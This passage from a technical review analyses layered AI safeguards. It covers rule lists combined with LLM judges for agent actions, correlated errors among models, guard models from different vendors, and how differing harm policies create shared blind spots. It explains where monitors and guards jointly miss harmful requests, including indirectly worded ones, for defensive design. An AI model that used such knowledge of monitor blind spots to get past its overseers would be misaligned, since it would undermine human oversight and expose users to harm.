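| All three | 560 | 13.4% | 1.9 to 2.1 | 1.2 to 1.4 |

The first row gives only lower bounds because the rules and a judge never missed the same action on that set. The ordering is the same in every row, but the confidence intervals overlap within each set, so the statistical evidence for a difference depends on pooling all three. The extra rules don't seem to explain the result on the second set, where the original rules gave 1.7 with each judge.

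Pooling also makes the rules and judges look somewhat more independent than they are. With escalations counted as catches, the four rules-and-judge pairs have pooled odds ratios between 0.7 and 2.2, where 1 would mean independence. Comparing actions only with others from the same set raises these to between 1.7 and 4.0. None of these higher ratios is significantly different from 1, but all four are above it, which suggests shared failure. The pooled ratios are lower because the rules did far worse on the third set than on the others, while the judges didn't. A developer whose agents produce a similar mix of actions would benefit from this difference, but one whose agents do only one kind of work wouldn't.

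The value of about 2 is also most misleading in the third set, because the rules miss so much there that complete coupling would score between 1.5 and 1.7. On a scale from 0 for complete coupling to 1 for independence, the four pairs range from 0.3 to 1.2, which is too wide to support a firm conclusion. A layer that misses 52.9 percent lets through about half of what its partner misses, even if the two are independent.

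Yang also used another team's collection, from which the rules and three judges evaluated the same 558 risky scripts. The rules missed 77 percent, and the judges missed between 60 and 73 percent. Pairing the rules with a judge gave results only about halfway between complete coupling and independence, while pairs of judges stayed near complete coupling. Yang counted warnings as misses, and part of the high miss rate may come from disagreement about which scripts should be blocked. Still, this is the only collection from outside the project, and it gives the weakest support for combining rules with a judge.

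What the judges see can also change the results. In the main comparison, Yang hid each action's short human-written description because it often named the danger. When a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, saw the descriptions, its misses on the third set fell from 7 to none. Tests that include the descriptions could therefore overstate a judge's ability to recognize danger from the action itself.

### How to count an escalation

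The verdict "review" escalates an action instead of stopping or allowing it. GPT-5.5 returned it for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, compared with 2 to 17 for the other judges and 3 for the rules. If escalations count as catches, GPT-5.5 missed 1.4 percent of the dangerous actions and was easily the best judge. Its miss rate rises to 9.8 percent, an ordinary result among the judges, when escalations are counted as misses.

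Five of Yang's conclusions reverse depending on whether escalations, which are requests for review, count as catches. Each time, counting them favours the judge that escalated most. For example, if escalations count, GPT-5.5 stopped 21 of the actions that the three Claude judges let through, but it stopped only 13 if nobody reviews the 8 it escalated. The comparison between four judges and a single judge with rules also depends on this choice. When escalations count as catches, the four judges together missed only 5 actions, fewer than the rules missed with any single judge except GPT-5.5.

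Yang had no human reviewers and so reports both counts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6 percent of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. If reviewers stopped the same share of GPT-5.5's 47 escalations, or about 6, its miss rate would be 8.7 percent, which is much closer to the strict count than to the generous one.

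Human reviewers are also about as different from a language model as a layer can be, yet they added very little in this study. Auto mode's classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the reviewers caught only 6 of those, or 5 percent. They did worse on the commands the classifier missed than on the rest, which suggests that some commands were hard for both.

Other reviewers may do much better. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the study to support its decision to make auto mode the default. People may also pay more attention to rare escalations than to frequent routine requests. Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of individual requests but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents. A developer who wants to count escalations as catches should measure how often the reviewers stop a dangerous action.

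### False alarms add up

Rules and judges wrongly flag different harmless actions too. The rules flagged 17 of the 246 harmless actions in the second and third test sets, and each of the four main judges flagged at most one of those 17. If the stack blocks whatever either layer flags, the user faces nearly as many false alarms as the two layers' totals added together.

Yang's first *AgentTrust* report shows the problems this can cause. The system sent a judge every action that the rules didn't block and used the more severe of the two verdicts. False alarms include warnings on harmless actions.

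| Layer | Missed, tuning set | False alarms, tuning set | Missed, second set | False alarms, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 5.4% | 2.3% | 6.4% | 2.1% |
| Judge only | 2.3% | 7.5% | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| Both | 0.8% | 9.0% | 0.3% | 4.8% |

Adding the judge to the rules removes most of the misses but doubles or quadruples the false alarms. Adding the rules to the judge raises the false alarm rate by only about 1.5 percentage points. The low miss rates for the two combined are very uncertain because each comes from a single missed action.

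In the second report, Yang lets the judge override the rules only when the judge is confident. This reduced misses on the second set from 6.1 to 0.9 percent and left false alarms at 2.1 percent. The confidence threshold has to differ between model providers, so a developer would need to reset it after changing judges.

A judge's error rates can change a lot even between versions of the same model. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions and wrongly flagged 4 of the 379 harmless ones. When Yang repeated the test with the older Sonnet 4.6, that model missed only 21 but wrongly flagged 76. Part of the difference may come from how Yang ran the test, since an earlier run labelled as Sonnet 4.6 missed 38 and wrongly flagged 6. The multiplication-equivalent values hardly changed between the main test and the repeat. The overlap between layers may therefore be more stable than any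 single layer's error rates, which are what users experience.

### Whether the result carries over to chat

Outside agent work, developers already combine written lists with classifiers. NVIDIA's guardrail for video generation, described in *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), uses a keyword list for explicit words and a guard model for prompts whose meaning is less obvious. The chat guard in *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, combines trained classifiers with word and pattern filters. It reaches 94 percent accuracy on adversarial prompts, but that score is for the classifiers and filters together, so it doesn't show how much the filters add.

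*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) argues that patterns and a classifier complement each other, because patterns are precise on known attacks and the classifier recognises new wording. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes the same contrast and adds that classifiers tend to flag legitimate questions about attacks. Both descriptions are plausible, but the second layer is useful only if it catches a reasonable share of what the first one misses.

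Written patterns may catch too little in chat to reduce misses as much as they do on agent actions. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) tested 75 hand-written patterns on 524 prompts, about half of which were prompt injections. The patterns' flags were right 99.2 percent of the time, but they caught only 14.1 percent of the attacks, compared with about 96 percent for a small trained classifier. If the two failed independently, adding the patterns would cut the classifier's misses from 4 percent to 0.04 × 0.859, or about 3.4 percent. In Yang's pooled agent data, adding the rules to a judge cut its misses from 10.5 to 1.3 percent. The chat patterns are closer to Yang's weak list of 50 than to the full rule layer.

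Independence is also less likely in chat. A command must follow a fixed syntax to have any effect, so a rule has something definite to match, but a person can ask a chatbot for the same help in many different ways. The indirect wording that got past Karne's guards and probes would get past a list of explicit words even more easily, so the two kinds of layer would often miss the same requests. Nobody has tested this in the stack that Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked because, as Yang points out, it has no hand-written rules.

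The agent result therefore gives a chatbot developer little reason to expect a word list to catch what a guard model misses. A list is more likely to help with harmful text that has a fixed form, such as a known attack template that people copy.

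## Guard models from different developers

If a word list adds little in chat, the obvious alternative is a second guard model from another company. Different engineers trained it separately, so it may miss different requests from the first. Yang's agent tests give some reason for doubt, because judges from OpenAI and Anthropic missed many of the same actions. The largest studies of shared errors, however, tested general language models on exam questions, not guard models.

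### How often two models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used models' answers from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, the study took the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong option. The 60 percent figure that the Gradient Institute cited comes from this study. The last three rows of the table come from a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding the others constant.

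| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, if models guessed at random | 13% | 33% |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Added if both models come from one developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added if both have the same base architecture | 7.6 points | no data |
| Added if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

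Choosing models from different developers only slightly reduces how often they give the same wrong answer. On Helm, accuracy matters much more than developer. Two average models from the same company give the same wrong answer an estimated 62 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for two accurate models from different companies. On Hugging Face, a shared developer or base architecture matters slightly more than accuracy.

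Company names can also be misleading. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, both got about 22 percent of the Helm questions wrong, and on those questions they gave the same answer 99.87 percent of the time. Two unrelated models seem unlikely to agree so closely, but Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that connects them.

Accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure of similarity,

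κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option if each samples its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Expected agreement is the agreement between two unrelated models with the same accuracies. Suppose two models each get 80 percent of ten-option questions right. Unrelated models would both be right 64 percent of the time and choose the same wrong option another 0.4 percent of the time. If the two models actually agree 80 percent of the time, κ is (0.80 − 0.644) / (1 − 0.644), or 0.44.

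Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. On both benchmarks, similarity (κ) rose strongly with accuracy. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend, and the researchers did not establish what does.

### Objections and later results

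Mistakes in the answer keys could explain part of the rise in similarity with accuracy, though nobody has shown how much. When a key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer appears to make the same error, and these false errors become a larger share of the total as models improve. Neither study's measure corrects for this. Suppose 3 percent of the labels on a set of two-option questions are wrong, and two models each appear to err on 8 percent of the questions. Even if their real errors are independent, the failure correlation (φ) would be about 0.32. For two models that appear to err on 35 percent of the questions, the same bad labels would produce a φ of only about 0.01.

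Almost every model tends to choose certain wrong answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) accounts for this by taking each pair among 38 models and estimating how often the other 36 chose the same wrong answer to each question. On average, pairs still shared more errors than expected by chance. The excess was 0.17 of the maximum possible among the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.09 among those that wrote least alike. The paper measures similarity by how much two models' responses to open-ended prompts shrink when compressed together. This measure could help a designer choose between general models, but a guard that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" produces too little text to compare.

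The multiple-choice format can also distort results. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested 24 models and found that, apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern in their errors was a preference for certain answer letters. But this pattern came mostly from one very small model, so it is unlikely to explain the much broader results above.

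Studies of other tasks mostly find shared errors too. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), different models' errors on numerical estimates had a correlation of 0.59, and errors were not distinguishably more alike among models from the same family. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Some of that correlation is to be expected, because an unpredictable event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. However, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models' deviations on 62 tasks and found correlations of at least 0.85 within one large group, but only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, the two best performers. Models from different developers can therefore fail quite differently, but knowing who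 developed them isn't enough to predict which ones will.

### From exam questions to safeguards

Kim and colleagues' measure has no direct equivalent for guards. A guard that misses a harmful request can give only one wrong answer, "safe", so two guards that both miss it always agree. The important quantity for a stack is how often both guards are wrong on the same request, and the 60 percent figure does not measure this. For example, two models could each err on 10 percent of questions and both err on only 1 percent, as expected if their errors were independent, yet still choose the same wrong option in 60 percent of those joint errors.

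A stack can also block whatever any guard flags, rather than follow a majority vote. On a test of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right. Blocking on any flag can stop a harmful request that only one guard recognizes, but it also blocks every harmless request that any guard wrongly flags.

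Guards also differ from models answering exam questions. Developers train guards on examples of harm and choose the thresholds for flagging content, and guards may miss harmful content because it is worded indirectly rather than because they lack knowledge. This training could make guards from different companies less alike than their base models, or more alike if the companies use similar examples.

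Judging which of two responses is better is closer to a guard model's task. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested six leading models and five smaller open ones on it. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection made for safety research, the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.32 for three Gemini models from a single company. On RewardBench, a general collection, the average was 0.42 for leading models from different companies and 0.40 for the three Gemini models. Adjusting for difficulty hardly changed the correlations among the leading models.

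Mistaken labels may account for much of this on RewardBench, where the GPT, Claude and Grok judges disagreed with the labels on only about 8 percent of pairs. On PKU-SafeRLHF they disagreed with the labels 29 percent of the time, which could reflect different preferences as well as real mistakes.

Errors were less correlated between judges of different capability than between judges from different companies. On RewardBench, the errors of a leading judge and a small open one had an average correlation of only 0.07. Adding the five small judges to the six leading ones raised the accuracy of a majority vote on PKU-SafeRLHF from 67.3 to 71.3 percent. On RewardBench, however, a vote of the three leading judges from different companies was more accurate than a vote of all eleven, at 93.3 percent compared with 91.5 percent. A smaller guard might therefore complement a large one well if it doesn't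 make too many errors.

### What guards from different vendors still share

**Base models.** NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 guard is built on Llama-3-8B, according to *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026). Llama-3-8B comes from Meta, which also makes Llama Guard. *PGuard* (2026) lists guards with different names that are built on versions of Qwen, a model family from Alibaba, which also makes Qwen3Guard. HiveTraceGuard-Pro, a guard for Russian and English, is built on Qwen too (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026). A developer could therefore buy guards from three companies and find that all three are built on the same model. It is uncertain how much this matters. Kim and colleagues found that a shared architecture increases agreement, but Hossain and colleagues found higher correlations within model families on one collection and lower ones on another.

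**Training sets.** Developers often combine public moderation datasets because labelled harmful examples are expensive to produce. Oblakov and colleagues found that at least 21 percent of the prompts in Aegis 2.0, a public test set, overlapped with their guard's training data. A newer NVIDIA guard also learned partly from data derived from Aegis 2.0. If Aegis 2.0 labels some kind of harmful request as safe, both guards may learn the same mistake.

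**Synthetic data.** Language models write or label much of the data used to train and test guards. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to extract rules from published policies, and used other language models to write examples that break or follow those rules. Guards trained on such examples could inherit the blind spots of the model that wrote them, even if the guards are built on different base models.

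Companies that tune their guards on the same public benchmarks have an incentive to fix the same failures and little incentive to find others. A benchmark's labels may also come from models related to the guards it tests. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took most of its labels from a majority vote of three language models, one of them a Qwen model, and then used those labels to score Qwen3Guard. A harmful request that Qwen models generally fail to recognise is more likely to be mislabelled in such a test, which would hide the guard's failure to catch it.

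### Ten moderation systems on documented failures

In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested ten moderation systems on 68 real conversations in which a chatbot had misbehaved, selected from a review of more than 700 reported incidents. They also tested the systems on a harmless version of each conversation, made by rewriting the chatbot's side.

| System | Form | Caught, of 68 harmful | Wrongly flagged, of 68 harmless |
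|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | Several models and fixed checks | 52 | 35 |
| LangChain evaluator | Instructions to a proprietary model | 47 | 8 |
| Lakera | Remote service | 38 | 33 |
| Granite Guardian | Open model | 34 | 17 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Remote service | 33 | 1 |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | Open models | 29 | 12 |
| Mistral Moderation | Remote service | 29 | 19 |
| ShieldGemma | Open model | 24 | 12 |
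| OpenAI Moderation | Remote service | 8 | 0 |
| Perspective | Remote service | 7 | 0 |

Le Jeune and colleagues calculate false-positive rates by dividing wrong flags by all flags instead of by all harmless conversations, so the counts are more useful than the rates. They report a rate of 40 percent for LLM Guard, but it flagged 51 percent of the harmless conversations.

Some of these systems were not designed to catch many of the incidents. More than a third of the incidents involved false information. Only 15 percent came from deliberate abuse, so the results are weak evidence of how well the systems protect against someone seeking dangerous help. Three general-purpose models that received the study's list of hazards did much better. GPT-4o caught 61 harmful conversations and wrongly flagged 5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet caught 60 and wrongly flagged 3, and Gemini 1.5 Pro caught 51 and wrongly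 flagged 2. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it drafted the harmless versions before people edited them.

Le Jeune and colleagues did not test combinations of different vendors' systems. A few entries combine several detectors, but each combination is a single product or comes from one vendor. It is almost impossible to tell from the totals how much a combination would help. The LangChain evaluator caught 47 harmful conversations and Azure's service caught 33. If either system could block a conversation, together they would catch 47 if Azure catches nothing new, about 57 if their misses are independent, and all 68 if they never miss the same one. They would wrongly flag only 8 or 9. A developer who already ran the evaluator would have good reason to test Azure's service as a second layer, and could do so using these 136 public conversations.

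### What larger comparisons of guards reveal

Recent comparisons cover more guards but still score each one separately. Wu and colleagues score 18 guards, and Kang and colleagues score 19. Oblakov and colleagues score 35 on 44 datasets but keep their own evaluation sets and code private. These scores show which guard does best overall, but a designer needs each guard's verdict on each case. Goel and colleagues ask researchers to publish case-by-case results for language models in general, and researchers who test guards should do the same.

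Scores broken down by subject are more helpful. In Kang and colleagues' tests, the best guard for finance was one of IBM's Granite Guardian models, the best for cybersecurity was MDJudge 2, and the best for video and music streaming was a guard running on GPT-4o. But a high catch rate in one subject can make a guard look like a more useful partner than it is. On legal text, Llama Guard 2 caught 87 percent of harmful cases and MDJudge 2 caught 50 percent. Llama Guard 2's F1 score, which combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are correct, was only 62 percent. This implies that about half of its flags were wrong, compared with about 4 percent for MDJudge 2. Much of its apparent strength on law therefore seems to come from flagging almost everything.

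False positive rates also vary between vendors. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guards on harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. On the prompts with three such words, Granite Guardian wrongly flagged 10.6 percent, Qwen3Guard 3.5 percent and ShieldGemma none. A stack that let either Granite Guardian or Qwen3Guard block a prompt would refuse between 10.6 and 14.2 percent of these prompts, depending on how much the two guards' errors overlap.

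Reading individual disagreements shows more clearly how guards differ. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) ran Llama Guard 3 and a Qwen model on the same 5,040 responses. The Qwen model flagged general explanations of subjects such as lock-picking, which Llama Guard let through because they weren't direct instructions. Llama Guard flagged some refusals because they named the harmful subject, while the Qwen model correctly classified them as refusals. Two vendors' models can therefore err differently, but not all the differences are useful, since flagging a refusal prevents no harm and the disagreement over lock-picking is partly about what the policy should forbid.

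Karne's tests remain the most informative on joint misses. The best pair was WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, and gpt-oss-safeguard, from OpenAI. Their φ works out at about 0.34 on the 344 requests that had got past Gemma in softer wording. Together they gave the protection of about 1.6 independent layers, but much of the gain disappeared when the two combined were allowed only as many false flags as one guard. The pair did somewhat better than Yang's pairs of judges, though the tasks were too different for a close comparison. A second vendor's guard can add protection, but a developer should expect only part of what independent failures would provide, and should measure the added protection on the current guard's misses before paying for it.

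### Running another company's guard

Five of the ten systems in *RealHarm* are remote services. A developer who uses one sends users' messages to another company, so the nurse's question about a poisoned patient would leave the service she chose. Removing names first reduces the exposure but may remove context that the guard needs. An open model such as Granite Guardian or Llama Guard can run on the developer's own servers, so messages don't have to go to another company. However, anyone can download it, including attackers who want to practise on it.

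A remote guard also adds a point of failure. A service that works 99.9 percent of the time is unavailable for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. During those minutes the developer must either refuse everything, as a strict stack would, or answer with one layer missing. Answering may be acceptable for ordinary subjects if the other layers are good, but it is a poor choice for the most dangerous subjects, since an attacker could wait for an outage or try to cause one.

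The vendor may change its model without notice, just as a provider in Yang's study sometimes answered with a different version than the one requested. A new version can have a different false-positive rate at the same threshold and can miss different requests, so earlier measurements of overlap no longer apply. A contract can require fixed versions and advance notice of changes. The developer should still regularly rerun a small, fixed set of harmful and harmless cases, because a change in the verdicts may be the first sign of an update.

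Responsibility for failures can become unclear when a developer uses another company's guard model. If a harmful answer gets through, the vendor can blame the developer's threshold and the developer can blame the vendor's model. *RealHarm* includes only incidents that could harm the organisation running the chatbot, mostly by damaging its reputation. Users are likely to blame that organisation whatever its contract with the vendor says. The developer therefore needs someone on its own staff to examine misses, handle complaints about false refusals and switch the guard off if it malfunctions.

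Finally, the developer should check that the guard doesn't run on the model it protects. This can easily happen by accident because some guard products work by prompting a general model from another company. If a chatbot built on GPT-4o uses a guard that also runs on GPT-4o, wording that misleads the chatbot may also mislead the guard. A guard closely related to the protected model may also be too lenient. In Goel and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-72B judged answers to exam questions without seeing the correct ones. It rated Qwen2.5-7B as right 71 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67 percent, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51 percent to 41 percent. The same preference appeared across nine judges and remained when accuracy was controlled for. The tests concerned factual answers, but they are a reason to avoid using a close relative of the protected model to guard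 its output.

The vendor should be able to name the base model, the main training sets and any outside model that the product calls. If the vendor won't disclose these, the developer can use the protected model as a judge on the same cases as the product and compare their mistakes. Near-identical mistakes, like those of text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, would suggest a common origin.

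## Different written policies compared with different models

A guard from another vendor won't catch a request that neither vendor's policy forbids. Catching it requires specification diversity, which means adding a layer with a different definition of what to block. Adding more models that enforce the same policy provides only implementation diversity.

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 harmful requests, 100 of which ask for a private person's home address. Its written policy forbids all of them except the address requests, which whoever wrote it didn't think of. Three models from different developers enforce the policy. Each misses 10 percent of what it forbids, and for simplicity their errors are independent, so only about 1 of the 900 forbidden requests gets past all three. The 100 address requests also get through, for a total of about 101. Adding more models that enforce the same policy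 would not bring that total below 100.

Two models now replace the three. One enforces policy A and the other enforces policy B, which forbids the address requests but not fraud. Each again misses 10 percent of what its own policy forbids. Together they miss 10 address requests, 10 fraud requests and 8 of the rest, or 28 in total. The failure correlation (φ) between these two models is −0.05, the slightly negative value that forced diversity is meant to produce. Between any two of the models that shared policy A, it is 0.47, even though their errors on the requests policy A forbids were independent.

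The second policy also causes the stack to block more harmless requests. Suppose policy B forbids every request for a person's address, and 4 percent of harmless requests are for the address of an old friend or a landlord. The model enforcing policy B blocks 90 percent of these, since it misses 10 percent of whatever its policy forbids. If each model also wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless requests that its policy allows, the two-policy stack blocks about 5.5 percent of harmless requests, compared with 3.0 percent for the three models with policy A. Most of the extra refusals come from the model enforcing policy B correctly.

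### How a policy reaches a safeguard

A policy usually starts as a taxonomy, a list of harm categories with definitions. Designers often borrow an existing one. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) and *ConsisGuard* (2026) describe separate guard models that both take their categories from S-Eval, a safety benchmark, so both could inherit any gap in it. But *YuFeng-XGuard* reasonably argues that a new proprietary list could introduce its own biases and inconsistencies.

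Taxonomies written by different organizations can still leave out the same thing. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, examined 174 categories from 17 taxonomies, including those of Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Of the 144 definitions they could classify, 104 describe the model's output, 25 the user's intent and 15 the user's own situation. None covers a child who mentions that someone is hurting them. Child abuse appears often, but always as something the model must not produce or help with.

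Egal and Taskin then sent five invented disclosures to six consumer chatbots. None of the 30 responses asked the kind of open follow-up question that specialists in interviewing children recommend, though all six chatbots recognised the harm when a child reported a friend's abuse and asked how to keep it secret. The sample is small, and the test can't show that the missing category caused the poor responses. Adding the category would also be difficult. Children often complain about their parents, so a sensitive detector would flag many ordinary remarks. The usual response to a flag is to block the message, which is wrong for a child who is asking for help.

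An omission can next enter through the labelled data, because a guard learns the policy from examples labelled by people or language models. *EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used three language models from different developers to label training data for a guard, and kept an example only if at least two chose the same category. It therefore dropped a request that all three judged harmful if each chose a different category. This rule removed 4.8 percent of the specialist examples, along with others on which the models disagreed. It makes the labels cleaner, but harms that fit no single category well are more likely to disappear from the training data.

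Some developers write a constitution, a set of rules that a language model uses to generate training material. In *ConsisGuard*, a teacher model writes explanations based on the constitution, and a later test checks whether the guard's explanations apply the constitution's rules correctly. A harm that the constitution leaves out is therefore missing from both the training and the test. *ConsisGuard* acknowledges that its constitution may not be exhaustive.

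Finally, a developer can supply the policy as text at run time. *SingGuard* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describe guards that accept custom rules. An omission is easy to fix once someone notices it, if the model follows the text. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested this on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. General models improved, and flagged roughly half as many posts, when given detailed rules and exceptions as well as category names. Llama Guard did much worse than the general model it was built on, and giving it the full policy didn't close the gap.

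Even models that follow a written policy may overlook the same parts of it. Majumdar and colleagues asked Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 to cite the rules behind their decisions on 1,000 posts that Bluesky had moderated. Gemma never cited 50.3 percent of the 177 rules, Qwen never cited 47.5 percent, and 40.1 percent were cited by neither. If the two models' omissions were unrelated, only about 24 percent would have been cited by neither. Some of these uncited rules probably applied to none of the posts, so the overlap doesn't prove a shared blind spot, but a developer should test them.

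A developer who buys a trained classifier usually gets the vendor's policy with it. The method in *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) is meant to correct for this without retraining. It reads a classifier's internal activations, estimates the probability that each verdict disagrees with the developer's policy, and reverses verdicts that are probably wrong. In the best of six combinations of classifier and dataset, it caught 81 percent of the unsafe content that the classifier had missed.

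### What low agreement between guards means

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared three guard models of the same size: Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, which comes from a research benchmark. The study ran these guards and four pretraining filters, which remove text before a model learns from it, on about 308,000 sentences from web pages.

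They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which uses the same formula as Goel and colleagues' κ. Expected agreement here is how often two guards would agree by chance, given how often each flags a sentence. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard had a κ of 0.604. Llama Guard had a κ of only 0.340 with MD-Judge and 0.301 with Qwen3Guard.

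A low κ doesn't show whether two guards disagree because their policies differ or because one makes errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sentences contain hate speech and another 50 contain private information. One guard's policy forbids both and the other's forbids only hate speech. Both guards apply their policies perfectly, so they disagree only on the 50 sentences with private information. They agree 95 percent of the time and expected agreement is 86 percent, so κ is (0.95 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86), or 0.64. Now suppose both policies forbid both kinds of sentence, but the second guard misses half of the 100 forbidden sentences while the first catches them all. They again disagree on 50 sentences, this time only because of errors, and κ is still 0.64.

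Differences in strictness also limit κ. On sentences that mentioned cisgender people, Llama Guard flagged 21.5 percent and Qwen3Guard flagged 43.6 percent. With rates that far apart, κ can't exceed 0.52, even if Qwen3Guard flagged every sentence that Llama Guard flagged. Part of the gap arises because Stranisci and colleagues counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe.

They attribute Llama Guard's lower agreement to its categories, which they trace to Meta's usage policy, while the other two guards use taxonomies from academic research. This explanation is plausible but hard to establish with only three guards, which also differ in base model and training data. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) traces Llama Guard 3's taxonomy to MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, so the origin of the categories is also less clear.

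The categories the guards assigned are better evidence of different policies. The table shows each guard's most common categories for the sentences that it flagged but no pretraining filter had.

| Guard | Most common categories, as a share of its flags |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Intellectual property 35%, privacy 34%, weapons 7% |
| MD-Judge | Representation and toxicity 75%, socioeconomic harms 12%, information and safety 10% |
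| Qwen3Guard | Non-violent illegal acts 24%, politically sensitive topics 23%, sexual content 20% |

The filters' specifications cover hateful, toxic or sexual text, but not violations of privacy or intellectual property. Most of MD-Judge's flags were for toxic text, which three of the four filters do look for. MD-Judge flagged 2,948 sentences as toxic that had passed every filter, so either the filters missed them or MD-Judge was wrong.

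MD-Judge may well have been wrong about many of them. Two student annotators read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3 percent of those that guards had flagged. They were deciding whether to remove text from a training set, which isn't the same as judging a chatbot's answer, and the sample was chosen to include many cases on which the systems disagreed. Still, when one guard flags text that another allows, a designer can't assume that the second guard missed a harm.

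The three guards have different taxonomies, but all of them over-flagged sentences that mentioned transgender people, at about 1.5 to 1.8 times the rate for sentences that mentioned cisgender people. The content of the sentences could explain some of this, but the guards appear to have learned similar associations.

### Two judges with the same instructions

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models and used two language models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, to judge the responses. This is an example of implementation diversity because two different models received the same instructions, which were to label each response a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer.

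The judges agreed almost perfectly on how often models refused harmless requests (correlation 0.990, κ 0.847), but the correlation was only 0.356 for how often models gave harmful answers. On one set of hateful prompts, the Llama judge labeled 0.11 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's responses as harmful, while the Qwen judge labeled 1.12 percent as harmful.

The instructions may explain this difference. They define a refusal by what the response does, such as declining or avoiding the question. They define an unsafe answer as one that helps with or agrees with "toxic, harmful, or discriminatory content", but they don't define those words, so each judge has to fill in part of the policy. The judges disagreed mostly about responses that gave indirect help or added a warning, which the instructions don't cover. Two models given the same vague policy can therefore behave as if they were following different,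 unwritten policies.

A human check doesn't settle which judge was right. One of the researchers reviewed 50 cases where the judges disagreed, and agreed with the Llama judge in 47 and the Qwen judge in 41. The researcher must therefore have agreed with both judges in at least 38 cases, which is possible only if the check treated the judges' differing labels as equivalent in those cases. Those labels were presumably "refusal" and "safe answer", so few of the disagreements can have been about harmful answers.

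More detailed policies don't remove the problem entirely. With Bluesky's full policy, Majumdar and colleagues' two models mostly chose the same label, but when they disagreed, they tended to cite different rules. On some posts, Gemma cited the definition of rudeness and labelled the post rude, while Qwen cited the exceptions and labelled it safe. Such disagreements show policy writers which rules need a clearer order of priority.

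### Categories that don't match

Comparing guards with different policies requires mapping one set of categories onto another, and much can be lost. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard built for the Singapore government with six categories: hate, insults, sexual content, violence, self-harm and other misconduct. Four of Llama Guard 3's categories (specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property and elections) have no counterpart among these, so flags in those four didn't count. *SalamahBench* (2026), a test of Arabic models, instead places unmatched categories under "Others", which at least keeps the cases in the test.

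Categories that seem to match can have very different definitions. Tan and colleagues matched their "insults" to Llama Guard's "defamation", which covers only verifiably false statements likely to damage a living person's reputation. Most insults aren't factual claims. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 score of 3 percent on insults in one test, compared with 56 percent for LionGuard 2, but this is weak evidence of how well Llama Guard enforces its own policy. Definitions of hate differ too. LionGuard 2's definition covers only traits protected under Singapore's constitution and employment guidelines, so it classes abuse aimed at someone's sexuality as an insult.

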